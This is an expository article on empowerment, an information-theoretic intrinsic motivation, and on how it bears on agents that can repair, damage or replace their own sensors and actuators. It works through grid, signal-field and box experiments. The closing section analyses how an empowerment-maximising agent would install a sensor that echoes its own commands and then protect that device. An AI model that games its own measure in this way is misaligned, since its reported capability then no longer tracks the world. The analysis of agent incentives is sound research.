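# Empowerment when an agent can change its own sensors and actuators: self-repair, sensor integrity and self-preservation

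## What empowerment measures and where the agent's body enters

Empowerment comes from information theory and measures, in bits, how much an agent's possible actions can change its own later sensor readings. An agent here is anything that both senses and acts on a world, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a computer game. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* because they wanted a utility function that a designer would not have to rewrite for every system and task. They started from the idea that money, rank in a group of chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player) are all worth having before one knows how one will use them. Researchers have since used empowerment mostly as an intrinsic motivation, a drive that gives an agent something to do when nobody has set it a task or a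 reward.

Empowerment depends on the agent's body. A robot has fewer options if a wheel breaks, or if its wheels work but its camera no longer shows where it has gone. If the robot's own actions can repair or damage the wheel or camera, empowerment may give it a reason to prefer some of those actions to others, even though nobody made staying intact one of its goals. How strong that reason is, and whether it favours repair at all, depends on details of the definition.

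### The definition

The perception-action loop is the cycle in which the agent acts, the world changes, and the agent senses the result. In the standard notation, S is the sensor reading, A is the action, and R is the state of everything else. At each time step, the agent reads S and picks A. The action and the current R together determine the next R, or only its probabilities, and the next R produces the next reading. Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel from the agent's actions to a later sensor reading, with the agent as the sender and the same agent some steps later as the receiver.

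Mutual information is the usual measure of how much gets through. It is the number of bits by which knowledge of the action reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the reading:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before anyone knows the action, and H(S|A) is what remains afterwards. The result depends on how often the sender uses each input, since someone who always sends the same symbol conveys nothing even over a perfect wire. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over inputs can achieve, which makes it a property of the channel alone. The n-step empowerment of a state r is the capacity of the channel from sequences of n actions to the reading at the end of them:

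E(r) = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), starting from r

The number n is the horizon. In this form, the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and does not check its sensors while carrying it out. In their review *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note that feedback during the sequence can raise empowerment, though most of the calculations they surveyed left it out.

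An agent on an open grid has a position sensor and five possible moves: north, south, east, west and stay. Each move leads to a different reading, and the move fully determines the reading, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information is just H(S). Its maximum, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, is reached when all five readings are equally likely. If a wall blocks the way north, trying to move north gives the same reading as staying. Four distinct readings remain, and the maximum falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Choosing evenly among the five moves would convey only 1.92 bits, because the shared reading would occur twice as often as any other. The agent reaches 2 bits by giving north and stay a combined probability equal to that of each other move.

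When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculated that an agent on the open grid can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 13 cells (3.70 bits) for two steps and 61 cells (5.93 bits) for five. There are 3,125 sequences of five moves, but sequences that end in the same reading are counted as one. With noise, each sequence can lead to a range of readings, and sequences whose ranges overlap add less to empowerment. The standard way to find the capacity is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the more distinguishable sequences until the value settles.

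An agent's empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value, if the result always looks the same to it, however many actions it has. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) applies this to death and other terminal states, where every action leads to the same state, which is sufficient for zero empowerment. Inoperational states are a broader category, covering any state in which no action affects later readings within the horizon. A robot that is stuck in mud, or blinded for longer than n steps, is also in an inoperational state.

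### From a measure to a decision rule

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining that the agent's controller has been removed and only its body is being studied. Two robots with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment, even if one runs a better program. The action distribution that achieves the maximum is a device for counting options, not a plan for the agent to follow.

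An agent needs a separate rule to choose actions based on empowerment. It usually follows a greedy rule, choosing the action whose next state has the highest expected empowerment.

a* = the action a that maximises Σ p(r′|r,a) E(r′), summed over next states r′

An agent that follows this rule is an empowerment-maximising agent. Klyubin and colleagues tested one in 2008 on a simulated cart with a hinged pole on top, a classic control problem. The controller could push the cart in either direction with 10 newtons of force. It calculated the ten-step empowerment of the state each push would lead to, using the pole's final angle as the sensor reading, and chose the push with the higher value. It balanced the pole upright without being given that goal. Once the pole leans beyond a certain angle, neither push affects where it ends up, and empowerment drops abruptly to zero.

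In the same experiment, some states in which the pole leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright pole, but no policy could reach them. The greedy rule chooses only among states that the agent's actions can produce, so a body with higher empowerment does not affect what the agent does if no available action leads to it.

Under the rule as written, the agent looks one action ahead and then counts its options over n further steps, but these two distances can be set independently. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a survey of intrinsic motivations, describes a version in which the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions by the empowerment it expects at the end. This matters when the first step towards a better state does not increase empowerment by itself.

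Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of the model and give the example of a predator. The chase takes time and energy and so lowers the predator's short-term empowerment, but the meal prolongs its life and raises its empowerment over a longer span. Repair can likewise use up steps now and raise empowerment later. A longer horizon is not always better, however. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of 100 cells and a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere and gives no basis for choosing between cells.

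### The two places where the body enters

The channel from an action to the next reading has two parts:

p(s′|r,a) = Σ p(s′|r′) p(r′|r,a), summed over next states r′

The first factor is the sensor mechanism, the probability of each reading given the state of the world. The second is the actuator mechanism, the probability of each next world state given the present state and the action. Klyubin and colleagues describe the pair as the agent's embodiment. Wheels, legs, cameras and whiskers affect empowerment only through these two mechanisms. Over a horizon of n actions, the actuator mechanism applies once for each action, and the sensor mechanism applies once, at the final reading.

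A motor fault and a sensor fault can therefore reduce empowerment by the same number of bits. Suppose the grid agent loses the motor that drives it north, so that "north" now has the effect of "stay". Four readings remain, and one-step empowerment falls to 2 bits. The same happens if the motor works but the position sensor gives the same reading in the starting cell and the cell to its north. Over two steps, the faults reduce empowerment by different amounts. Without the motor, the agent can reach only 9 of the 13 cells, which gives 3.17 bits. With the faulty sensor, it can still reach all 13 but confuses two of them, which gives 3.58 bits.

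An actuator adds no empowerment if no sensor registers its effects, and a sensor adds none if no action can influence what it measures. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a continuous version of empowerment in which the capacity depends on the product of two matrices. One gives the sensitivity of the future state to the actions, and the other selects the components of that state which the agent senses.

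Empowerment also does not depend on what the readings mean. If a wiring fault made the sensor report "east" for west and "west" for east, the five readings would still be distinct and the agent would still have its 2.32 bits. Capacity measures whether the readings distinguish outcomes. The formula does not include the stronger requirement of sensor integrity, which is that a sensor still reports the part of the world it was meant to report.

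### Three ways in which a body can vary

In the first case, an outside process chooses the body. A designer or a simulated evolution computes empowerment for different sets of sensors and actuators and keeps the set that scores higher. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that this works even if the agent knows nothing about empowerment, and their later simulations of sensors evolving around a signal source took this approach. Such results show which bodies score well, but not whether an agent with a good body would look after it.

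Empowerment can be compared across different bodies because it is always measured in bits. According to Salge and colleagues, this holds even for an agent that has changed its form completely. The comparison depends, however, on how finely the modeller divides up the sensor readings. Their review describes an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the modeller rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because from 1.5 it can end on either side of a rounding boundary, though nothing else differs between the two positions. A difference in empowerment between two bodies is therefore meaningful only if the divisions reflect what each body's sensors can resolve.

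An agent's body can also change during its life through causes the agent doesn't control. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) mention an animal that loses a leg or goes blind, and argue that a good measure of motivation should carry over and adapt to the new condition. In this example, the body's condition is another part of the world that can vary.

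The agent's own actions can also change its body, as when it recharges a battery, cleans a lens, or bends an axle by driving off a ledge. The greedy rule can lead the agent to choose one condition of its body over another only in this case.

Much formal work on embodied agents rules out this last case at the start. In *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014) study how simple a robot's controller can be, and they treat the sensor and world mechanisms as fixed and "not modifiable by the agent". They acknowledge that both change as living things develop, but set development aside to study learning. Yet their idea that the body is part of the world removes this restriction. They count it as such because, from the controller's side, body and environment both lie beyond the incoming and outgoing signals.

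It is enough to take that literally. Write the world state as r = (e, b), where e is the environment and b is the body state, the condition of the agent's sensors and actuators. The sensor mechanism becomes p(s|e,b) and the actuator mechanism p(e′,b′|e,b,a). A camera with a cracked lens does not need a new sensor mechanism, because the one mechanism already covers what the camera shows when the lens is whole and what it shows when the lens is cracked. The laws stay fixed while the state they apply to changes. E(r) is then a function of environment and body together, and the formula for it is the same as before. When accidents alone change the body, the probability of b′ does not depend on a. When the agent can change it, it does. The difference lies entirely in the transition probabilities. (An outside choice of body does not fit into r in this way, since the designer's comparison takes place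 outside the loop.)

The grid example can be extended by giving the agent, which has five moves and a one-step horizon, a sixth action that permanently disables its position sensor. Once the sensor is disabled, every reading is blank. While the sensor works, the agent can produce six distinct readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. This is higher than it was without the sixth action, because disabling the sensor counts as an option like any other. After the agent disables the sensor, every action gives the same blank reading and empowerment is zero. The greedy rule scores next states, so the agent keeps its sensor working by choosing an ordinary move, which leads to a state with 2.58 bits, over the sixth action, which leads to a state with none.

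### What the agent's model must contain

An outside observer who knows both mechanisms can compute all of this. An agent computing it for itself needs a model of them, though a limited one is enough. Salge and colleagues specify this model as p(s|a,r), the distribution of sensor readings that follow from action sequences, for the states those sequences can reach. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) also requires only a short-term forward model. Under the greedy rule, the model must cover one more step, because the agent has to evaluate the states its next action could lead to.

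Once r includes the body, the model must also predict how each action changes the body state, what actions would achieve with damaged or restored actuators, and what readings damaged or restored sensors would give. A robot with a dead camera can value repairing it only if its model represents what the repaired camera would show. If the model treats the body as fixed, an action that affects only the body appears to change nothing, so the robot has no reason to repair itself or avoid damage.

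The agent must also know its current condition. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) makes the general point that empowerment can drive an agent's choices only if the agent can distinguish between states of its environment. An agent that cannot do this must use a channel averaged over all of them. According to Salge and colleagues, empowerment calculated this way is never higher than empowerment with partial knowledge of the state, which is never higher than empowerment with full knowledge. Sensors therefore supply the final reading by which the formula counts outcomes and also let the agent identify its starting state, including the state of its own body if they can detect it.

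An agent with a poor model maximises a poor estimate of its empowerment. Salge and colleagues (2014) describe an agent that avoids part of its world because it has not explored there enough to predict the outcomes, which therefore look random. The same could happen with a limb that the agent has never used in working order. The agent would predict the limb's effects only vaguely, so the restored body would look barely controllable and the estimated gain from repair would be small. Salge and colleagues assumed an exact model in their own experiments and wrote that the understanding of incomplete models was only beginning.

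## Evolving sensors and actuators in a simulated signal field

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and began using it to choose between bodies the same year. Their group at the University of Hertfordshire had already been treating the perception-action loop as a communication channel, and in 2004 they traced how information passes from an agent's actions into its surroundings and back to its sensors. *A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (Klyubin et al., 2005) summarises the lesson of that work, which is that optimising information flow can produce structure in a system, and that the result reflects the agent's body and environment.

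A related line of work in the group was about robots that do not know their own bodies. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani (2006), in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, gave a Sony AIBO robot dog 100 streams of camera data, one for each cell of a 10-by-10 image. The robot had no information about where in the image each stream came from, or about what its two neck motors did. It moved its head at random and computed the distance in information between every pair of streams:

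d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

Each term is the uncertainty that remains about one stream once the other is known. Neighbouring parts of an image usually look alike, so their streams are close by this measure, and the robot could arrange all 100 streams into a map. The researchers scored the maps on a scale where zero is a perfect match with the true layout and random placement scores about 0.52. Maps of the square image averaged 0.051.

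The robot then made each of eight head movements 50 times and recorded how the image shifted across its map. To test what it had learned, the researchers projected a moving picture onto a wall, and the robot had to find the head movement with the most similar effect. It chose correctly in roughly 75 to 80 per cent of trials using two video frames, and in 90 to 94 per cent using ten.

A robot could learn the model it needs to compute its own empowerment in much this way. Olsson and colleagues argue that such a robot can also adapt when its body changes, because it can keep relearning what its actions do. The body did not change in their experiments, however. *Machine learning–driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology*, by Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin, later used mutual information to let a robot learn parts of its own structure from its internal, proprioceptive signals. In both projects,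 the robot learns about a body that somebody else has chosen. In the signal-field experiments, the experimenters know exactly how the sensors and actuators work, and they vary the body.

### The world, the sensor and the search

The world is an infinite square grid with a signal source in one cell. The signal's strength is 1/d² at distance d from the source and 2 in the source's own cell. The agent occupies one cell and has five actions: stay, or move one cell north, south, east or west.

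The agent's sensor consists of detectors at fixed positions relative to the agent, so they move with it. Each detector samples the signal in its own cell, but the agent receives only the identity of the detector with the strongest signal. If several tie, the sensor picks one of them at random. A sensor with 20 detectors therefore has 20 possible readings. Because the signal weakens with distance, the selected detector is always the one nearest the source.

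Klyubin and colleagues allowed up to 20 detectors, anywhere in a 21-by-21 square centred on the agent. They scored each layout by the agent's four-step empowerment from a given starting cell, minus a small charge for each detector:

fitness = four-step empowerment − 0.001 × number of detectors

The experimenters added the penalty to favour the more economical of two otherwise equally good layouts, and they describe its exact size as arbitrary.

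An evolutionary algorithm searched for the best layout, starting from five random ones. In each generation, the five layouts produced five offspring each, and the five best among parents and offspring went on to the next generation. Each offspring received between one and ten mutations, each adding or removing a detector, so the search could occasionally make large jumps. The algorithm skipped layouts it had already evaluated. The experimenters ran the search at least ten times for each starting cell, with 1,000 generations per run, and kept the best layouts.

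### Clusters near the source, arcs far from it

The 2005 experiment used six starting cells. A companion experiment, described below, fixed the sensor and evolved the actions instead. The table gives the four-step empowerment of the best result in each case. Starting cells are given as the number of cells east and north of the source.

| Starting cell | Best evolved sensor (bits) | Best evolved set of actions (bits) |
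|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

Near the source, the best detectors formed a compact cluster. This cluster surrounded an agent that started at the source, but for an agent that started ten cells to the east, it lay over the source at the far western edge of the square. Such a sensor registers the agent's approximate direction and distance from the source. Farther away, the best detectors formed a thin arc, which registers little except direction.

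In the extended 2008 version, Klyubin and colleagues moved the starting cell east from the source, one cell at a time, to a distance of 20. Clusters had the highest empowerment up to distance 11, and arcs had the highest from 12 onwards, although the population already contained arcs at shorter distances. Klyubin and colleagues had not built this switch into the model, and they compare it to a phase transition, since the layout changed abruptly while the distance changed gradually.

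The number of possible readings explains much of this. Four moves can take the agent to 41 cells, and a sensor that distinguished all of them would give log₂ 41 = 5.36 bits. With 20 detectors there are only 20 readings, so some cells must share a reading, and empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits however well the search places the detectors. The best sensors at (0, 0) and (10, 0) reach this limit.

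The size of the square determines the position of the switch. A detector in the source's own cell always wins, because it registers 2 and no other detector can register more than 1. Each of the agent's 41 possible end cells puts the source at a different place relative to the agent. If a detector is at one of these places, some sequence of moves is certain to make it win. Twenty detectors at 20 of these places therefore give 20 certain readings, which is the full 4.32 bits.

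But a detector can be at most ten cells from the agent in each direction. When the agent starts ten cells east of the source, 25 of the 41 places lie within this square, enough for all 20 detectors. At 11 cells there are 16 places, and at 12 there are nine. A cluster on nine places gives 3.17 bits, less than the 3.248 bits that the best arc still gives at a distance of 20. Extra detectors could help a cluster separate some places beyond the edge, so these counts are a minimum, but they show why clusters lose their advantage so suddenly at about this distance. Once the source is well outside the square, the winner is always a detector on the side facing it, and which one wins depends mostly on direction, which favours an arc.

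The same count gives the published figure for the diagonal start at (10, 10), where fifteen of the possible places lie within the square and log₂ 15 = 3.907.

It also explains a difference Klyubin and colleagues noticed when they repeated the search. Layouts for (0, 0) and (10, 0) varied from run to run with no change in empowerment, while the other four were almost the same each time. They suggest that the varying layouts lie on a plateau where many solutions are equally good. At the source, any 20 of the 41 places will do, which already allows about 269 billion equally good layouts. At (10, 10), only 15 places are inside the square, and a cluster that reaches the published value this way has to use them all.

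In their review, Salge and colleagues highlight the change from a two-dimensional sensor to an essentially one-dimensional one, because the definition of empowerment contains no assumption about what kind of quantity a sensor should measure. The experiment supports this within a narrow range of designs, since every candidate sensor reported only which detector was strongest. The search could not produce a sensor that reported signal strength, which an agent far from the source could have used to work out its distance as well as its bearing. The experiment found the best arrangement of this one kind of sensor for each place, and two arrangements were useful.

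### Evolving the actions for a fixed sensor

In the companion experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave the agent a fixed sensor with 16 readings that indicated the rough direction of the source. The search could now choose up to ten actions, each a jump of up to four cells horizontally and four vertically. It again included a small penalty for unnecessary parts.

At the three starting cells nearer the source, four evolved actions were enough for empowerment to reach 4 bits, the most that 16 readings allow. The order of the jumps does not affect where the agent ends up, but four different jumps can lead to as many as 35 end cells over four steps, more than twice the number of readings. At the three more distant cells, the agent could not travel far enough in four steps to change its bearing much, so empowerment stayed at 2.807 bits, equal to seven distinct readings, and the penalty cut the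 set to two or three actions. When the experimenters allowed longer jumps, empowerment reached 4 bits at all six starting cells, again with four actions.

Repeated runs produced many different sets of actions with identical empowerment, and these varied much more than the sensors did. Klyubin and colleagues explain that an agent chooses what to send into the world, but its sensors have to pick up information in whatever form the world presents it. The agent can therefore make up for an awkward set of actions by combining them differently, but it has no comparable way to make up for a poorly placed detector. On this view, evolution should put less pressure on actuator design than on sensor design.

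Real muscles and limbs use a lot of energy and have mechanical limits, which the simulation left out. The experimenters expect that including these constraints would have made selection for specific actuators much stronger. They predict weak selection only where such constraints are not substantial.

Some of the variety also has a simpler explanation. The sensor limited the channel's capacity in both experiments, but by very different margins. In the sensor experiment, 41 end cells mapped to at most 20 readings. In the actuator experiment, ten jumps could combine to reach as many as 715 end cells, and the sensor had 16 readings. With so many more end cells than readings, many action sets will reach the ceiling, whatever the general difference between sensing and acting. Sensor layouts also varied in the two starting cells where they reached their own ceiling. A fairer test of the experimenters'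 explanation would pair a very fine sensor with a few short-range actions to see whether the variety disappeared.

### Sensors that have to earn their cost

Empowerment alone gives no reason to remove a sensor. Adding a sensor that leaves the others unchanged cannot lower the channel capacity, because the agent could always ignore it. For removal to be favored, a penalty for having the sensor must be added separately.

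Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has eyes but lives in the dark. If sensing uses energy or processing, a search that uses empowerment as fitness will tend to remove the eyes. If the agent can produce a flash that its eyes can see, the search will keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash has no practical use, because together they form a channel from an action to a sensor reading.

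Capdepuy's doctoral thesis from the same group, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), gives biological examples of the resources that sensing requires. A fly's eyes use around a tenth of its metabolic energy. The blind cave fish *Astyanax mexicanus* lives in darkness and has no working eyes as an adult, although members of the same species in lit water do. Its eyes begin to develop but stop early, and Capdepuy notes that nobody yet knew how much of this was due to evolution and how much to developing without light. Any theory in which useless organs waste resources would predict the loss of the eyes, so the fish illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for empowerment over rival theories.

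In 2014, Salge and colleagues looked back on the sensor experiments and wrote that with a penalty on each sensor, some sensors "would reliably disappear" while others gave enough empowerment to justify their penalty. This holds for the penalty the experimenters used, which was so small that it could remove only detectors that contributed almost nothing. For example, going from 19 distinct readings to 20 adds 0.074 bits, while the penalty for the extra detector is 0.001.

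A larger penalty per detector would have removed useful detectors. If every new detector adds one distinct reading, then n detectors give log₂ n bits, and each adds less than the one before. At a penalty of 0.1 bits per detector, the best number is 14, because the fourteenth adds 0.107 bits and the fifteenth only 0.0995. The search would therefore select 14 detectors over 20, even though the agent could distinguish fewer outcomes with 14. Empowerment doesn't determine how many bits a unit of energy is worth, so the modeller has to choose, and that choice determines which working sensors are worth having.

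The fitness function also omits part of what sensors do for an agent. It fixes the starting cell and counts how many outcomes the agent can distinguish from the final reading, so a detector adds no fitness by helping the agent find out where it is starting from. Yet an experiment with a real robot in the 2008 paper shows that knowing the starting state can raise empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues laid an AIBO on a desk, where it tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. At intervals they put a book in the way. The effect of a tilt on the distance reading depended on whether the book was there, so knowing whether it was there increased the robot's average empowerment.

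The robot had no book detector. The experimenters evolved a two-state memory, updated only by the robot's own actions and readings, and selected for higher empowerment. Whenever knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find a memory that captured most of the possible gain, and its state matched whether the book was present. A sensor that adds nothing to the final reading could be worth having for the same reason, because it lets the agent know which actions will have which effects.

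### What the outer search leaves open

Klyubin and colleagues say an agent can increase its empowerment by going to a part of the world where its actions have clearer effects, or by modifying its sensors and actuators. In their simulations, an evolutionary algorithm made all the modifications, although their wording suggests that the agent makes them. None of the agent's five moves could add, remove or damage a detector, and the body state was constant throughout every evaluation. The agent did not follow a policy either. The algorithm calculated the effects of all 625 sequences of four moves and scored the layout.

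The experiments show that empowerment can rank bodies, but an agent with the best possible cluster of detectors could still act on a different motive, or on none. An agent that does maximise empowerment might look after even a mediocre sensor carefully if its actions could damage that sensor.

The ranking also holds only for the starting cell. Suppose an agent has 13 detectors, one in its own cell and one in each cell it could reach in two moves. If it starts at the source, it can choose which detector ends up nearest to the source, so its four-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. If it starts 20 cells to the east, its westernmost detector is always nearest. Every sequence of moves then gives the same reading, so empowerment is zero even though the agent's body is undamaged. Empowerment is also zero in all the neighbouring cells, so the greedy rule gives the agent no reason to head back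 towards the source.

To choose a body for an agent that travels, a designer would have to average over the places it visits. Klyubin and colleagues define an average of this kind, in which the empowerment of each context counts in proportion to the probability of that context:

average empowerment = Σ p(c) E(c), summed over contexts c

But how often an agent is in each place depends partly on its behaviour, so the best body now depends on the controller, which the original measure deliberately left out. Salge and colleagues add that the body also influences behaviour. An agent that has evolved its sensors for a particular niche and then acts to maximise empowerment will tend to move towards the states where those sensors and its actuators work best together, which keeps it in the niche.

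Klyubin and colleagues claim that empowerment gives faster feedback than survival, because a body's empowerment can be calculated at once, whereas its effects on survival appear late and often indirectly. They think it unlikely that living things measure and maximise empowerment directly, and propose a weaker possibility, that evolution produces organisms which approximate the same result. The signal-field experiments cannot test even this weaker possibility, because they use empowerment as the fitness function. A test would have to let agents live and reproduce under some other criterion and then check whether the survivors had high empowerment.

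### Designing robot bodies since then

Later researchers have applied the idea to simulated robots with limbs. *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution* (2021) addresses the problem that a designer cannot list in advance every task a robot will face. Its method searches for bodies that can easily reach many different states in a predictable way. An evolutionary loop mutates the candidate bodies, has each one carry out randomly chosen action primitives (short, ready-made movements), and computes an information-theoretic score from the results. No robot has to learn a behaviour or perform a task before it is scored.

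The score is closely related to empowerment. Both are high when an agent can reliably produce many different outcomes, but the score uses randomly sampled actions, while computing channel capacity requires a search for the most informative distribution over actions. Random sampling is often a worthwhile tradeoff for a designer, because the design search has to assess many bodies and only needs to rank them roughly.

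*Empowered Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) applies empowerment to a growing body rather than a finished one. A cellular automaton is a grid of simple cells that update according to their neighbours. The paper treats each cell as an agent and selects for high mutual information between what the cells do early in development and what they sense later. Its hypothesis is that this will help the cells grow together into a target shape, since building a body probably requires control and coordination over long distances and times. The channel from the cells' actions to their later sensing runs through the developing body, but the selection is still external.

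Several design systems from 2025 and 2026 judge bodies by task performance instead. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train a controller and a value function, which predicts future reward, on up to 50 robots. They then freeze the value function and adjust a new design in the direction that raises its predicted value, in design spaces with more than 1,100 continuous parameters. Researchers in this area know of the alternative, since *Shape Your Body* cites the task-agnostic work of 2021 and a survey of the field, *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), cites the 2005 empowerment paper.

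*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses empowerment, but not to design sensors. The modeller chooses the matrix that selects what the agent senses, and so decides which effects of the agent's actions count toward its empowerment.

Two of the task-based systems come closer to an agent that changes its own body. In *BodyGen* (2025), a single policy alters the robot's morphology during a design stage and moves the robot during a control stage. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) has the same two stages and tests them on twelve tasks, including swimming, crossing rough terrain and pushing objects. The policy starts from one of four simple bodies and modifies it step by step. The return from the control stage is then the score for body and controller together.

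Replacing that return with empowerment would give a policy that builds itself an empowered body but does not maintain it, because the design stage ends before the robot starts to move. A robot that can repair itself has to choose at each moment between repairing its body and using it, with whatever sensors and actuators still work.

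## The pushable box and the value of a working sensor

A robot that can repair itself needs some way to tell which repairs are worth making. A small experiment in the paper that introduced empowerment is a starting point for judging sensor repairs. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent's sensor reported the box's position.

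### One box, four versions

The agent has its usual five moves, and the sensor always reports the agent's position. In two of the four versions, the sensor also reports the box's position. A fixed box blocks the agent like a wall, while a pushable box slides one cell ahead of the agent. The table gives the range of five-step empowerment over all starting cells.

| | Agent does not perceive the box | Agent perceives the box |
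|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

The figure of 5.93 bits is log₂ 61, the empowerment on an empty grid. All four versions have the same empowerment when the agent is more than five cells from the box.

Empowerment falls slightly near a fixed box. An agent right beside the box loses three of its 61 cells: the one under the box and the two farthest in line behind it, which it can't reach in time because walking round the box takes two extra steps. Its empowerment is then log₂ 58 = 5.86 bits, the published minimum. An agent diagonally next to the box loses only the cell under the box.

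Near a pushable box that the agent perceives, empowerment rises by up to 1.86 bits, to about 221 distinguishable outcomes. The agent can now tell apart paths that end in the same cell but leave the box in different places, although it can reach no more cells than before. Suppose the agent has two moves and the box is in the next cell to the east. Going east and then west returns the agent to its starting cell with the box one cell farther away, whereas staying put twice leaves the box where it was. In total, two moves give 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, compared with 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits, on the empty grid.

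Without the box sensor, this gain disappears and the agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A pushable box never blocks the agent, so it has no effect on the agent's position. A fixed box does affect the agent's position because it makes some moves fail, and Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with no box sensor could notice the changed results of its actions and infer that something in the world was different.

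Sensing the fixed box doesn't change the agent's empowerment. The box's coordinates are the same after every sequence of moves, so including them in the sensor reading can't distinguish outcomes that looked the same without them.

### Which sensors are worth keeping

A sensor therefore adds to empowerment only as far as it detects something the agent can affect. In their review, Salge and colleagues extend this to an agent whose abilities change, arguing that once it can no longer affect the box, it might just as well lose the ability to sense it. Empowerment likewise gives a robot that cannot influence the weather no reason to repair its rain gauge, even if its owner bought the robot to measure rain.

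This conclusion applies only to the final reading, and in the published box maps the position of the box is known. An agent that did not know where a fixed box was could not predict which of its moves would fail, so a box detector might still be worth keeping, like the AIBO's memory of the book.

An agent that loses track of its starting state can calculate a much lower empowerment. Salge and colleagues (2014) describe an agent on an infinite grid that knows what its moves do but not where it is. It cannot predict the position reading that any move will produce, so it calculates its empowerment as zero. If it knew its position, the same four moves would give 2 bits.

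### Noise and a dirty lens

The box experiment compares sensors that stay the same throughout. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes that the standard set-up for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, also does not allow the agent's sensors or available actions to change. An agent that can clean or damage its sensors must also work out what each change is worth.

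The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, favours keeping a sensor clean. It states that processing a signal cannot increase the information the signal carries about its source. If a smudge, static or a worn contact alters a sensor's output in a way that depends only on that output and on chance, the altered reading cannot contain more information about the agent's actions than the original did. This holds for every way of choosing the actions, and therefore for the maximum, so adding such noise can never raise empowerment.

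Take an agent on the open grid with five moves, a one-step horizon and a position sensor behind a dirty lens. The sensor goes blank 40 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does, and is otherwise correct. A blank reading says nothing about the move, while any other reading identifies it completely. The capacity is therefore 60 per cent of the original:

0.6 × log₂ 5 = 0.6 × 2.32 = 1.39 bits

Suppose the agent also has a separate maintenance action that cleans the lens and isn't counted as one of its moves. Cleaning leads to a state with 2.32 bits and every ordinary move leads to one with 1.39 bits, so an agent following the greedy rule cleans the lens at once.

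Cleaning the lens helps an agent without memory more. The figure of 1.39 bits assumes that the agent knows its starting cell, but a memoryless agent knows this only when its current reading is not blank. On a very large grid, its average empowerment is therefore close to 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.84 bits, and cleaning the lens raises it to the same 2.32 bits.

Empowerment depends on how a sensor fails as well as how often. If the sensor reports one of the other four cells at random 40 per cent of the time, instead of going blank, the agent can no longer tell good readings from bad ones, and empowerment falls to 0.55 bits. But the consistent swap of east and west described earlier does not reduce empowerment. Under the inequality, noise cannot increase empowerment but need not reduce it. An empowerment-maximising agent has no reason to correct a fault that leaves its outcomes as distinguishable as before.

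On the grid, cleaning the sensor adds no more empowerment once every outcome has its own reading. Models with continuous readings have no such natural limit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* deliberately adds noise to the sensor, partly because the capacity would otherwise be infinite. In such a channel, halving the typical size of an already small error adds about one bit for each quantity the agent senses and can control. The agent could therefore keep gaining from finer cleaning, and when it stops depends partly on how much noise the modeller assumes will remain.

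### A sensor that echoes commands

The data-processing inequality compares a sensor with a degraded version of the same sensor. It does not cover a replacement that gets its readings from somewhere else.

Suppose the agent can replace its position sensor with a device that reports the last command it sent to its wheels. Each of the five commands always produces its own reading, so empowerment is 2.32 bits. It stays at 2.32 bits even if the wheels are broken, because the device doesn't detect whether the agent moved. With the original position sensor and broken wheels, every command is followed by the same reading, so empowerment is zero.

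An agent with broken wheels and a working position sensor can thus gain 2.32 bits by repairing the wheels or by installing the echo. If each takes one action, the greedy rule ranks them equally. If repairing the wheels takes two actions and raises the score only after the second, the agent installs the echo. After that, repairing the wheels would leave the score at 2.32 bits. The agent would still have a reason to protect the echo device, since losing it would return the score to zero.

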